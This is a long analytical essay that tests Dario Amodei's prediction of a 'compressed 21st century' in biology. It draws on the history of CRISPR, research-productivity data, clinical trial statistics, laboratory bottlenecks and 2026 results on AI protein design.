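If major discoveries came by luck alone, at only one a year across tens of thousands of laboratories, the same person would almost never make two. In neuroscience, more than one person has done so. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden created optogenetics together. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells a sample so that a microscope can show finer detail. Amodei mentions all three techniques. Feng Zhang, a co-author of Deisseroth and Boyden's first optogenetics paper, went on to lead one of the teams that first edited human cells with CRISPR.

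Skill is one explanation. Another is that a scientist with one famous success gets more money, better students and earlier news of other laboratories' work. Deisseroth, Boyden and Zhang also learned from one another, so they are not three independent cases of talent.

Krauss's ten great tools show much less repetition, since no two share an inventor. Most of the inventors were little known at the time, and their average age was 34, compared with 39 for other Nobel-winning discoverers. Three published their tool as part of a doctoral thesis. This suggests that a funder in 1930 would have had trouble finding these people in advance, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because ten cases are very few and everyone is less famous before a first great success than after it. Only four people have won two Nobel Prizes in the sciences, although two of them, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless, were great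 inventors of methods.

Economists have also studied what happens when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang reported that after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The loss is real, but smaller than we would expect if a handful of irreplaceable people were responsible for most progress. In a later study of 452 such deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found that people who had never worked with the star then published more in the star's field, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some talented outsiders had apparently stayed away while the star was alive.

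That result supports Amodei in one way, because it implies that science wastes some of the talent it already has, but it gives less support to the idea that talent is the main thing missing. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* suggests that outsiders sometimes do better because established scientists can become trapped by the habits, questions and methods they know. An AI trained on everything biologists have written might have the same problem.

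### Whether the discoveries came late

Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in 1922, including calculus and natural selection. When several teams reach a result within months of each other, after decades in which nobody did, the most likely explanation is that something they all needed had just become available. A brilliant person could not have made the discovery much earlier, and more researchers would mainly have duplicated it.

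Krauss found a similar pattern among lucky discoveries. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he examined more than 750 major discoveries and found that about one in six involved a reported moment of luck. These usually came soon after a new tool, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them. This supports Amodei's emphasis on tools but goes against his claim that discoveries come late. It doesn't show whether the tools themselves could have come sooner.

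PCR probably could have been invented earlier. Kary Mullis, a chemist at a biotech company, thought of it in 1983, and by his own account it needed little more than a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat. Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described the basic idea in 1971, and by 1976 biologists had isolated the heat-resistant enzyme that later made the method practical. Nobody else seems to have been about to invent it. But PCR also needs short pieces of made-to-order DNA that match each end of the target. These were slow and difficult to make until around 1980, and biologists knew few sequences worth copying. The avoidable delay may therefore have been only a few of the twelve years between 1971 and 1983.

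Simultaneous discoveries can also mislead in the other direction. Scientists read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so three teams may take up a problem at the same time because it has become fashionable, years after they could have solved it.

### CRISPR from 1987 to 2013

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, and that it took another 25 years for people to realize they could use it to edit genes. This leaves out most of what happened in between. In the 1980s biologists knew of a strange DNA sequence, but nobody knew it was connected to immunity.

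| Date | What researchers learned | What they needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | The bacterium *E. coli* has a repeated DNA sequence with unrelated "spacers" between the repeats | DNA sequencing |
| 1993–2000 | Many very different microbes have similar repeats | DNA from more species |
| 2002 | Certain genes, named *cas*, lie next to the repeats | Whole genomes to compare |
| 2005 | Some spacers match the DNA of viruses and of plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria | Sequences of those viruses and plasmids |
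| 2007 | Bacteria that survive a virus gain new spacers, which make them resistant to it | The suspicion that spacers provide immunity |
| 2008–2011 | The system cuts DNA, using RNA copied from the spacers as a guide, and one version also needs a second RNA | Proof of the immune function |
| 2012 | Researchers can direct the cutting protein, Cas9, to a DNA sequence they choose | Knowledge of all the working parts |
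| 2013 | The system can edit genes in human cells | A programmable Cas9, and knowledge of how cells repair DNA |

Yoshizumi Ishino's team in Japan came across the CRISPR repeats while studying a neighboring gene. Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar ones in a salt-loving microbe. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* describes how he then searched the literature by hand and found the Japanese team's paper. By 2000 he had identified the repeats in 20 organisms, according to Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR*. An AI would have made the connection in seconds, and Amodei expects it to find links like this between distant facts.

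The next step was harder to speed up because recognizing that a spacer came from a virus required that virus's sequence, and few viruses had been sequenced. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* attributes the long mystery about CRISPR's function partly to this lack of sequences. Even in 2003, when Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with everything in the databases, only 88 resembled anything known. *Gene editing therapy for cardiovascular diseases* recounts that three teams, including Mojica's, independently published the match in 2005, which strongly suggests that the discovery had only recently become possible.

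A clever enough biologist might have guessed the answer without the databases. In 2007 Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco exposed bacteria to viruses and checked whether the survivors had new spacers. That experiment needed no new instrument, and somebody could have done something like it in the 1990s. But they would have needed a reason to suspect that the repeats were involved in immunity, and the repeats were one of many unexplained features of bacterial DNA.

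Biologists quickly saw CRISPR's potential once they knew what it did. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed in 2008 that the system attacks DNA, and pointed out that this might make it useful for editing genes. Amodei says this realization took 25 years, but it came within one to three years of biologists understanding the system. They spent the remaining four or five years finding out which parts were necessary and making them work together. Two groups independently programmed Cas9 in 2012. *CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* credits one of them, Martin Jinek and colleagues, with the single guide RNA that made the method convenient.

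CRISPR also depended on earlier work in other areas. Cas9 only cuts DNA, and the gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. *The State-of-the-Art of Gene Editing and its Application to Viral Infections* traces research on these repairs back to yeast experiments in the 1970s. It also describes two older kinds of programmable DNA cutter, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. Both worked, but researchers had to design a new protein for every target, while CRISPR required only a new piece of RNA. Part of the advance in 2012 was therefore an easier way to do something already possible, and biologists adopted it quickly because they already knew what they wanted it for.

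Some of the delays in those 25 years were plainly avoidable. Several journals rejected Mojica's 2003 finding, which delayed him by more than a year. With better reasoning, researchers might have found the link to viruses a few years sooner from the sequences then available, and a larger, better-coordinated effort might have finished the laboratory work after 2005 in three years instead of seven. Cutting the first 18 years to 14 and the last seven to three would have left a gap of 17 years, about a third shorter. These are guesses, and a country of geniuses in 1987 would also have worked on sequencing itself, which could have saved much more time. But the example Amodei relies on most isn't evidence that intelligence alone would have made the discovery ten times as fast.

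The history of CRISPR also fits badly with his claim that a tiny number of people make the major discoveries. *Perspectives of RNAi, CUADb and CRISPR/Cas as Innovative Antisense Technologies* concludes that so many groups contributed that it is hard to credit any one of them. Similarly, Eric Lander, then president of the Broad Institute, described breakthroughs as "ensemble acts" that take a decade or more in an article excerpted by WBUR (2016). Lander had an interest in the matter, since his institute was in a patent dispute over CRISPR and spreading the credit widely may have reduced its rivals' share. Vence's *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* notes that the article did not disclose the dispute. Still, the published papers and their dates show that at least a dozen laboratories made necessary contributions.

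### The failures nobody counts

Krauss's evidence supports Amodei's claim that great tools often come from small projects. Most of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator in 1929 for about $25, which is less than $500 today. These figures seem to cover only materials for a prototype, not salaries or buildings. Lawrence's later accelerators cost far more. Genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's list, became cheap only after a public project that took 13 years and about $3 billion.

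The larger problem is that people remember neglected projects only when they succeed. Suppose scientists start 10,000 neglected projects and 100 prominent, well-funded ones. If ten of the neglected projects and five of the prominent ones lead to major discoveries, two-thirds of the discoveries come from neglected work. But only 0.1% of the neglected projects succeeded, compared with 5% of the prominent ones. A historian who looks only at the 15 successes will conclude that funders have poor judgment, when in this example they chose rather well.

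Hindsight has the same effect on claims that a discovery came late. Genotopia calls Lander's account a "Whig history", a term for history written as steady progress toward the present. To a biologist in 1987, the repeats reported that year were one oddity among thousands, and most of the others have led nowhere. Only in a Whig history are they obviously the beginning of gene editing. McCarty points out that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still has hundreds of genes with unknown functions. One of them may be the start of something as important as CRISPR, but no one can yet tell which.

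Amodei could reply that AI doesn't need to pick out the promising oddities in advance. If copies are cheap to run, millions of them can look into every oddity, including the 99.9% that lead nowhere. This is a good reply for work that copies can do by reading and reasoning. It is weaker for biology as a whole, because each idea eventually has to be tested in a laboratory, and testing ten times as many bad ideas takes ten times as many experiments.

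A fairer test of Amodei's claim would be to give an AI only what biologists had published by 2000 and ask it to choose the most promising unexplained findings. If CRISPR ranked near the top and most of the other findings listed had also proved important, that would be strong evidence that better judgment can find discoveries early. Removing everything written later would be as difficult as in Hassabis's proposed test with general relativity, but the experimenters could use far more text.

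### Tools that depend on other tools

Scientists must sometimes make one discovery before they can make another. Amodei calls this serial dependence, and gives it as one reason he expects a tenfold speedup instead of a hundredfold one.

Several of Krauss's ten tools were developed to overcome the limits of earlier ones. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope, an earlier instrument for studying tiny particles, was too limited. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, to get past the limits of the ultracentrifuge. Krauss thinks inventors of tools usually start from a fault in an existing one. If so, nobody can make all of the next century's tools at once, because many of them will be inspired by faults in tools that don't exist yet.

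But tools can also develop independently, as some microscopes did. *Editor's view* lists a series of Nobel-winning advances, including Frits Zernike's phase-contrast microscope, which makes transparent cells visible, and Ernst Ruska's electron microscope. Zernike and Ruska worked in the same period on different physical principles, and neither needed the other's invention. By contrast, Eric Betzig's much later method for seeing individual molecules in cells relied on fluorescent proteins that biologists first found in jellyfish.

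CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, which Amodei gives as examples, all required the ability to read and handle DNA, but once biologists had that, they could work on all three at the same time. His premise therefore holds within a generation of tools but not from one generation to the next. AI could quickly develop everything that present tools allow, but would then have to build and use some of the new tools before it could learn what they make possible.

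### Whether the easiest tools came first

Nine of Krauss's ten great tools date from 1954 or earlier, partly because a tool needs decades to produce four Nobel Prizes. But the tools a graduate student can build for a few hundred dollars may also have mostly been found, and the remaining ones may be harder.

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, the pace of progress divided by the research effort behind it. They found that it had fallen in several fields, including medicine, agriculture and semiconductors, as Luksha (2025) summarizes in *AI as the Catalyst of the New Paradigm of Science?* Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Clancy, in *Science is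 getting harder*, adds that the Nobel-winning work of the 1980s doesn't look especially notable beside that of the 1940s to 1970s, even though scientists published many more papers in the 1980s.

If the figure for the whole economy applied to biology, steady progress would require doubling the effort every 13 years. After AI had made 50 years' worth of progress, continuing at today's pace would take about 14 times today's effort, and going ten times as fast would take about 140 times. The United States alone has 500,000 life scientists, and 140 times their effort is equivalent to the work of 70 million people. Amodei's country of 50 million, working at ten times human speed, could supply that much thought. But Bloom and colleagues base their measure of effort on research spending, which also pays for laboratories and materials, and more thought doesn't directly supply those.

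Falling productivity also makes Amodei's target easier to reach, because he compares AI with what human biologists would have done without it. If their work keeps getting harder and their numbers stop growing, they would make less progress in the next century without AI than they did in the last, so AI will have less progress to compress.

A new tool can reverse the decline for a while by making a class of experiments cheap. According to McCarty, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA also fell, from about $20 per letter in 2000 to $0.10, but has been flat or rising since 2020. McCarty thinks making DNA synthesis another hundred times cheaper would be one of the best ways to speed up biology. AI could help with this, but he doesn't think it is necessary.

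### AlphaFold as proof of principle

Amodei cites AlphaFold and AlphaProteo as evidence that AI can do this kind of work. AlphaProteo is a Google DeepMind system that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. Physicists and chemists had spent decades trying to calculate how proteins fold, and AlphaFold did far better than any of their methods. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, treats protein folding as a "root node" problem. Solving such a problem makes it possible to solve many others, much as the major discoveries Amodei describes do.

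AlphaFold's makers could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, many of them with X-ray diffraction. They could also test it in a regular blind contest, running since 1994, that scored predictions against structures not yet published. For most questions about living cells, nobody has data that good or a test that clear. McCarty gives the example of moving a plant gene into *E. coli*. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it, so they have to try.

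More importantly, people invented AlphaFold. It shows that AI can be one of biology's major discoveries, but Amodei's virtual biologist would have to make such discoveries itself. Amodei recognizes the difference and calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain. In a *Nature* review of Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Evans argued that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence than AlphaFold that AI can invent methods, since at least one contains a completely new construction, though a mathematical construction doesn't have to work in a living cell.

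### How much of the tenfold figure survives

Tools clearly matter as much to biology as Amodei believes, though nobody can put a percentage on their contribution. Small projects have produced some of the best tools, and many such projects can run at the same time. The evidence that a few gifted people are responsible is mixed, and the evidence for long, avoidable delays is weaker still. A large supply of very able researchers would probably speed up the invention of tools, but the evidence doesn't establish a tenfold speedup.

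The number of discoveries per year equals the number in progress divided by the years each one takes. If one arrives each year and each takes 25 years from first clue to working tool, as CRISPR did, then 25 are in progress at any time. If AI cut the 25 years to 17, as in the rough estimate for CRISPR, ten discoveries a year would require 170 in progress. If it cut them to five, 50 would be enough. Amodei guesses that hundreds of discoveries remain to be made, which would be enough in either case. But he hasn't counted them, and to produce results within a decade, most would have to be well past the stage that CRISPR had reached in 1987.

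Inventing tools ten times as fast would not make all of biology ten times as fast unless the rest of the field kept up. The table shows the overall speedup if the rest of the field continues at its present pace. In one column, the other work happens alongside the invention of tools, and the two kinds of progress add up. In the other column, each advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, and the percentage is the share of time spent inventing tools.

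| Share due to major tools | Rest goes on alongside | Rest comes afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 8.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |

With Amodei's figure of one half, ten years of powerful AI would bring between 18 and 55 years of progress if AI sped up only that half tenfold. He expects 100 years of progress because he assumes that AI would speed up the rest of the work too. That work has been slow so far. Researchers programmed Cas9 in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

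## Whether a century of biology could fit into a decade

Amodei predicts that within 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, biology and medicine will make the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Progress would be between five times (50 years in 10) and twenty times (100 years in 5) as fast as it is now. He bases the prediction on his guess that AI could speed up the invention of new tools at least tenfold. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2027, the earliest date in his latest forecast, the period would end between mid-2032 and mid-2037.

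Nobody can check the prediction directly, because nobody will see what biologists would have done by 2090 without AI. Amodei suggests looking back at the 20th century for a sense of scale, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would achieve. He also lists specific outcomes, which are easier to check.

### What the century would contain

| Area | Prediction | What might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural ones | Fast-evolving hospital bacteria |
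| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening, and cures for most people already affected | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage already done |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions that come from the brain's structure |
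| Aging | A human lifespan of 150 years | Studies may be too short to confirm it |

He also expects better treatment of most other illnesses, including diabetes and heart disease, and more control over weight, appearance and reproduction. He admits that he used no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong about details.

Two of these predictions go beyond a century of progress at the present pace. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. After another 100 years at that pace, the death rate would be 13% of today's (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95% reduction would take 148 years.

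Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But another 35-year gain would bring it only to 110. Much of the earlier gain also came from preventing childhood deaths, which can't be repeated. Amodei recognizes this second problem but still trusts the trend because he thinks smooth trends in complex things always combine very different causes.

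### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more labor, land or capital while everything else stays fixed. An air force with more pilots than planes gains very little from another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much faster or better a task would go with more intelligence and no other changes. The returns are very high for proving a theorem, which requires little besides thought, and close to zero for waiting to see whether a tumor comes back.

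He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, ethics and habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
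- The laws of physics make some things impossible, such as traveling faster than light.

Extra intelligence can be of little help in predicting a chaotic system, because small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

Biology's complexity usually offers more hope for prediction than chaos does. McCarty describes an experiment in which scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice. About 40% of the mice died as newborns, and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Related proteins can often do a missing protein's job, but biologists can't yet predict when they will. Better measurements could improve that prediction, whereas they hardly help with chaos.

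Amodei considers slow experiments, poor data and complexity the main obstacles in biology, and thinks human rules become important once trials begin. He ran into the data problem himself when he worked on measuring proteins in bulk. His results didn't show which type of cell a protein came from or which part of the cell it had been in.

He expects these obstacles to hold AI back severely at first but less over time, because AI can work on all of them except the laws of physics. For example, it might develop a test in a laboratory dish that replaces a test on live animals. He and his critics disagree mostly about how much of this AI could do in ten years.

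### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop. People spend three of those years thinking, which includes choosing a target, designing molecules and analyzing results, and seven on experiments and trials. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the total is

*3 ÷ 100 + 7 = 7.03 years*

The program is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and even infinitely fast thinking would not bring it below seven years. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, making a share *f* of a job instantaneous speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). For faster thinking alone to make the program ten times as fast, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the original time.

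The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats the seven years as fixed. If four of those years go on eight six-month rounds of experiments, an AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only four rounds would save another two years, bringing the total to about five. There is some evidence that AI can do this. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' score with less than half the chip time, although those experiments were on small language models, not cells.

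Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. At seven and a half years, each program would be 1.6 times as fast. If companies ran the same number of programs at a time, they would produce 3.2 times as many successful drugs a year. That would transform the industry, but it is about a third of what a tenfold speedup requires.

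### Many programs at once

As with new tools, the pace of drug development depends on how many programs are under way as well as how long each one takes. Suppose biologists always have 100 programs under way, each lasting ten years, so that ten finish every year. If AI then shortens new programs to seven years and lets biologists run 1,000 at once, about 143 will eventually finish every year. That is 14 times as many as before, even though each program is only 1.4 times as fast.

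The results take a while to appear. The table assumes that the original 100 programs continue as planned.

| | Finished after 5 years | Finished after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 100 |
| AI starts 143 new programs a year | 50 | 529 |
| AI starts 1,000 new programs on the first day | 50 | 1,100 |

At today's rate of ten a year, 529 programs would take 53 years and 1,100 would take 110. A century's worth of results could therefore arrive within a decade without AI making any single program much faster. But in this example, AI adds no results in the first five years. The five-year end of Amodei's range is possible only if programs take less than five years.

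This reasoning explains why Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though both require an average pace at least 100 times today's. He thinks experiments have a minimum duration, and that scientists have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. One year is too short because almost everything, including animal experiments and new laboratory buildings, would have to work the first time. Ten years allows for several attempts, and AI could run enormous numbers of projects in parallel.

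The argument is weak because a thousand years of research also contains much longer chains of discoveries than a hundred years does. If seven-year programs must learn from one another, only one generation of them fits into a decade, while a century has room for ten generations of ten-year programs. Running more programs in parallel produces many first-generation results but can't produce the second generation sooner. The argument works much better for laboratory research, where a round of experiments may take weeks, than for medicine, where the informative experiments are on people.

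Drug programs also compete for the same patients. According to *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026), Bristol Myers Squibb's recent trial of admilparant, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause), enrolled about 1,255 people. Roughly 100,000 Americans have the disease. Eighty trials of that size would need all of them, and some are too ill or unwilling to take part. AI could recruit in more countries and share one placebo group among several drugs, but the number of patients would still limit the number of trials.

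Parallel programs are also less useful if they share a mistake. For decades, many companies developed Alzheimer's drugs that attack the protein beta-amyloid, and nearly all of the drugs failed. A million copies of one model might all favor the same theory, and researchers would then learn little more from a thousand trials based on it than from a few.

### Clinical trials and large effects

Dataconomy reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, has said AI can't shorten clinical trials because they follow strict protocols and timelines. Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks much of the delay occurs because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to find out whether it does more good than harm.

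The statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs about

*patients per group = 16 ÷ d²*

where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the typical variation between patients (the standard deviation). An effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and one of 0.8 requires only 25. A drug that works four times as well can have a trial one-sixteenth the size.

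Amodei's example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. In Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial of more than 43,000 people, 170 had caught COVID-19 by the final analysis, 162 of them in the placebo group. If AI produces drugs that work this well, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for a few attempts within the decade.

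But nearly everything about COVID-19 favored speed. The virus spread so fast that the trial produced a result within four months. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and scientists had already studied mRNA for decades. The United States also granted only emergency authorizations in December 2020, and didn't fully approve Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021.

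A drug's large effect doesn't make its rare side effects easier to detect. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, doctors can be 95% sure only that the reaction affects fewer than about one person in a thousand, however well the drug works. A large effect also doesn't make a slow disease develop faster. To show that a pill taken at 55 prevents Alzheimer's at 75, researchers must wait twenty years or find a blood test or scan that reliably predicts who will get it. Amodei hopes AI will supply such markers, especially for aging, along with animal and cell models that better predict what happens in people. Showing that the markers are reliable would still take years of patient data.

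### Where the time went for rentosertib

Rentosertib, another drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much of a trial's length is unavoidable. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

*Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* describes the first trial to test whether the drug seemed to help patients. At 21 sites in China, 71 people took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The first patients enrolled in April 2023, and the last had a final checkup in August 2024. Testing a 12-week treatment took 16 months, mainly because each site found, on average, only about one patient every four months.

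Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could forcibly breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than before, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026). In the placebo group, the amount fell by about 20 milliliters. Each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for a good part of the difference.

Phase 3, the large trial that regulators usually require before approval, began 25 months later. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on September 9, 2026. By then, 41 months had passed since the start of the earlier trial, in which each patient had needed to take the drug for less than three months. Much of the remaining time went to recruitment, analysis, permissions and planning. Amodei's complaint about unnecessary delay looks fair here, and better organization could reduce this kind of delay.

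The new trial compares rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. Insilico Medicine says the trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which would be late 2029 to late 2030. Insilico began the project in 2019, so the drug would have taken ten or eleven years, about as long as an ordinary one. The AI that designed the molecule was far weaker than today's, so this doesn't test Amodei's prediction. But it shows that saving a year or two at the start makes little difference if the trials stay the same.

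The admilparant trial shows what can go wrong at this stage. Johnson reports that the 60-milligram dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the 120-milligram dose missed statistical significance, and Bristol Myers Squibb didn't say by how much. By the formula above, groups of about 418 patients can reliably detect an effect of 0.2. If Insilico divides its patients evenly, its groups of 160 can reliably detect only effects above 0.32, so rentosertib has to work rather well for the trial to succeed.

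### Better tools and fewer drugs

Jack Scannell, who studies drug development, and three colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backward in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

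The decline is a problem for Amodei's argument because it happened while research tools were improving. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. If new tools drive progress in medicine, drugs should have become cheaper to develop. Scannell and colleagues attributed the decline to the difficulty of improving on successful old drugs, more cautious regulators, excessive spending by companies, and too much reliance on testing huge numbers of molecules.

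In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation that is more encouraging for AI. Companies use laboratory and animal tests to decide which molecules to try in people, but many of these tests predict human results poorly. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between a test's results and human results by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

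This limits what a country of geniuses could achieve by only generating drug candidates, since a poor test will pass the wrong ones however many there are. It could achieve more by finding better tests, which is the sort of problem where intelligence might have high returns. In 2020 Scannell and colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010. They credited part of this to better information, such as genetic evidence about which proteins cause disease. Eroom's law was therefore a long trend whose causes people could change, and AI might change them further.

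### Slow and costly laboratory work

McCarty thinks the main bottlenecks in biology are physical rather than computational. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA, pasting it into a loop of DNA and putting the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process up to a week. If a biologist spends one day planning and seven cloning, an AI that plans instantly would save one of those eight days.

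Much of the waiting in biology experiments is for cells to divide. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Biologists also run fewer experiments than they would like because of cost. Making a single human gene to order, for example, costs several hundred dollars.

Robots could do more of the work, but experiments often go wrong in unexpected ways. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't have been there. Amodei's AI could also ask a technician to look, but only if it already suspected a problem.

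McCarty's proposals show that some of these limits can be eased. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia, doubles every 9.4 minutes, so growing DNA in it instead of *E. coli* could take less than half as long. Biologists might also find ways to clone genes without living cells. His biggest hope is a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. More than a hundred scientists are working toward one, but he thinks computation alone won't be enough because they would first need far better data on how real cells change over time.

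Amodei would agree with most of this, and differs from McCarty mainly on the order. McCarty wants faster experiments and better measurements first, so that scientists can build more powerful biological models, while Amodei expects a general AI to invent the faster experiments. Amodei has the stronger argument here, because a general AI doesn't need a complete theory of the cell before it can suggest a quicker way to clone a gene. But his AI would start with today's laboratories, so its first inventions would come at today's speed.

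### Automation, institutions and politics

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy rather than from research. They think that people overestimate how much of past growth came from deliberate research, and that research depends on equipment, materials and labor from the rest of the economy. They also doubt that AI could do all of a researcher's job, including the hands-on parts, without being able to do most other jobs.

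Erdil and Barnett's main claim is about economic growth, and it is compatible with Amodei's. Preventing Alzheimer's would be a great achievement even if it barely affected economic statistics. But their point about labor and equipment applies directly to biology. Running ten times as many experiments would require many more laboratories, mice and technicians, which an AI without a body can't supply by thinking alone. If they are right, a century of biological progress may not fit into a decade until there are capable robots and factories to build them.

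The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on institutions. In a footnote, Amodei names him as a careful thinker who has raised the possibility that social limits will leave superior intelligence with little to add, though Amodei doubts that Cowen fully holds this view. Cowen told Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025 that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He thinks government, health care and education, which make up a large part of the economy, will be slow to change. He also said that the extra growth would make an enormous difference over several decades, so he was disputing the speed of the change more than its eventual size.

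Dean Ball writes in Arena Magazine that a treatment designed for a single patient can't go through an ordinary trial, which needs a group of people taking the same drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would need new rules, and Congress might have to write them. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system or set up jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Ball replies that for decades people have had good ideas for reforming American health care but have lacked the political will.

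Amodei's best answer is that although drugs are slow to develop, doctors and patients generally use the ones that work. Medicine has a better record of adoption than nuclear power or supersonic aircraft. Strong demand would also put pressure on regulators. A government that made voters wait five years for an obviously effective cancer cure would be very unpopular, and patients might travel to countries that already allowed it. The argument is weaker for preventive treatments, whose benefits patients cannot see, and for the small improvements that make up much of medical progress.

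### AI in the laboratory by December 2026

In November 2025, Kauderer-Abrams said it was too early to judge AI-designed drugs because the first wave had only just reached early human trials (Tech Brew, *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*, 2025). A year later, there was still little evidence from patients but much more from laboratories.

**Protein design.** Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude could design small proteins that do this, called binders, as well as or better than leading human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets. For one target, TNFα, which the arthritis drug Humira blocks, Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders that worked on the human, monkey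 and mouse versions, but the more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic didn't know why. None of 90 designs was confirmed to attach to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to.

Other groups had similar successes. In a daily news digest, *SpaceX's FCC approval clears AI computing for orbit*, Linford (2026) reports that 35 working proteins were designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The digest also covers a *Nature* study in which an AI platform designed peptides (short chains of amino acids) to treat obesity. These peptides act on two receptors at once and beat the strongest natural binders.

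These are real gains at an early stage. A binder still has to reach the right tissue, have a useful effect there and be safe, and most candidates fail on at least one of these counts.

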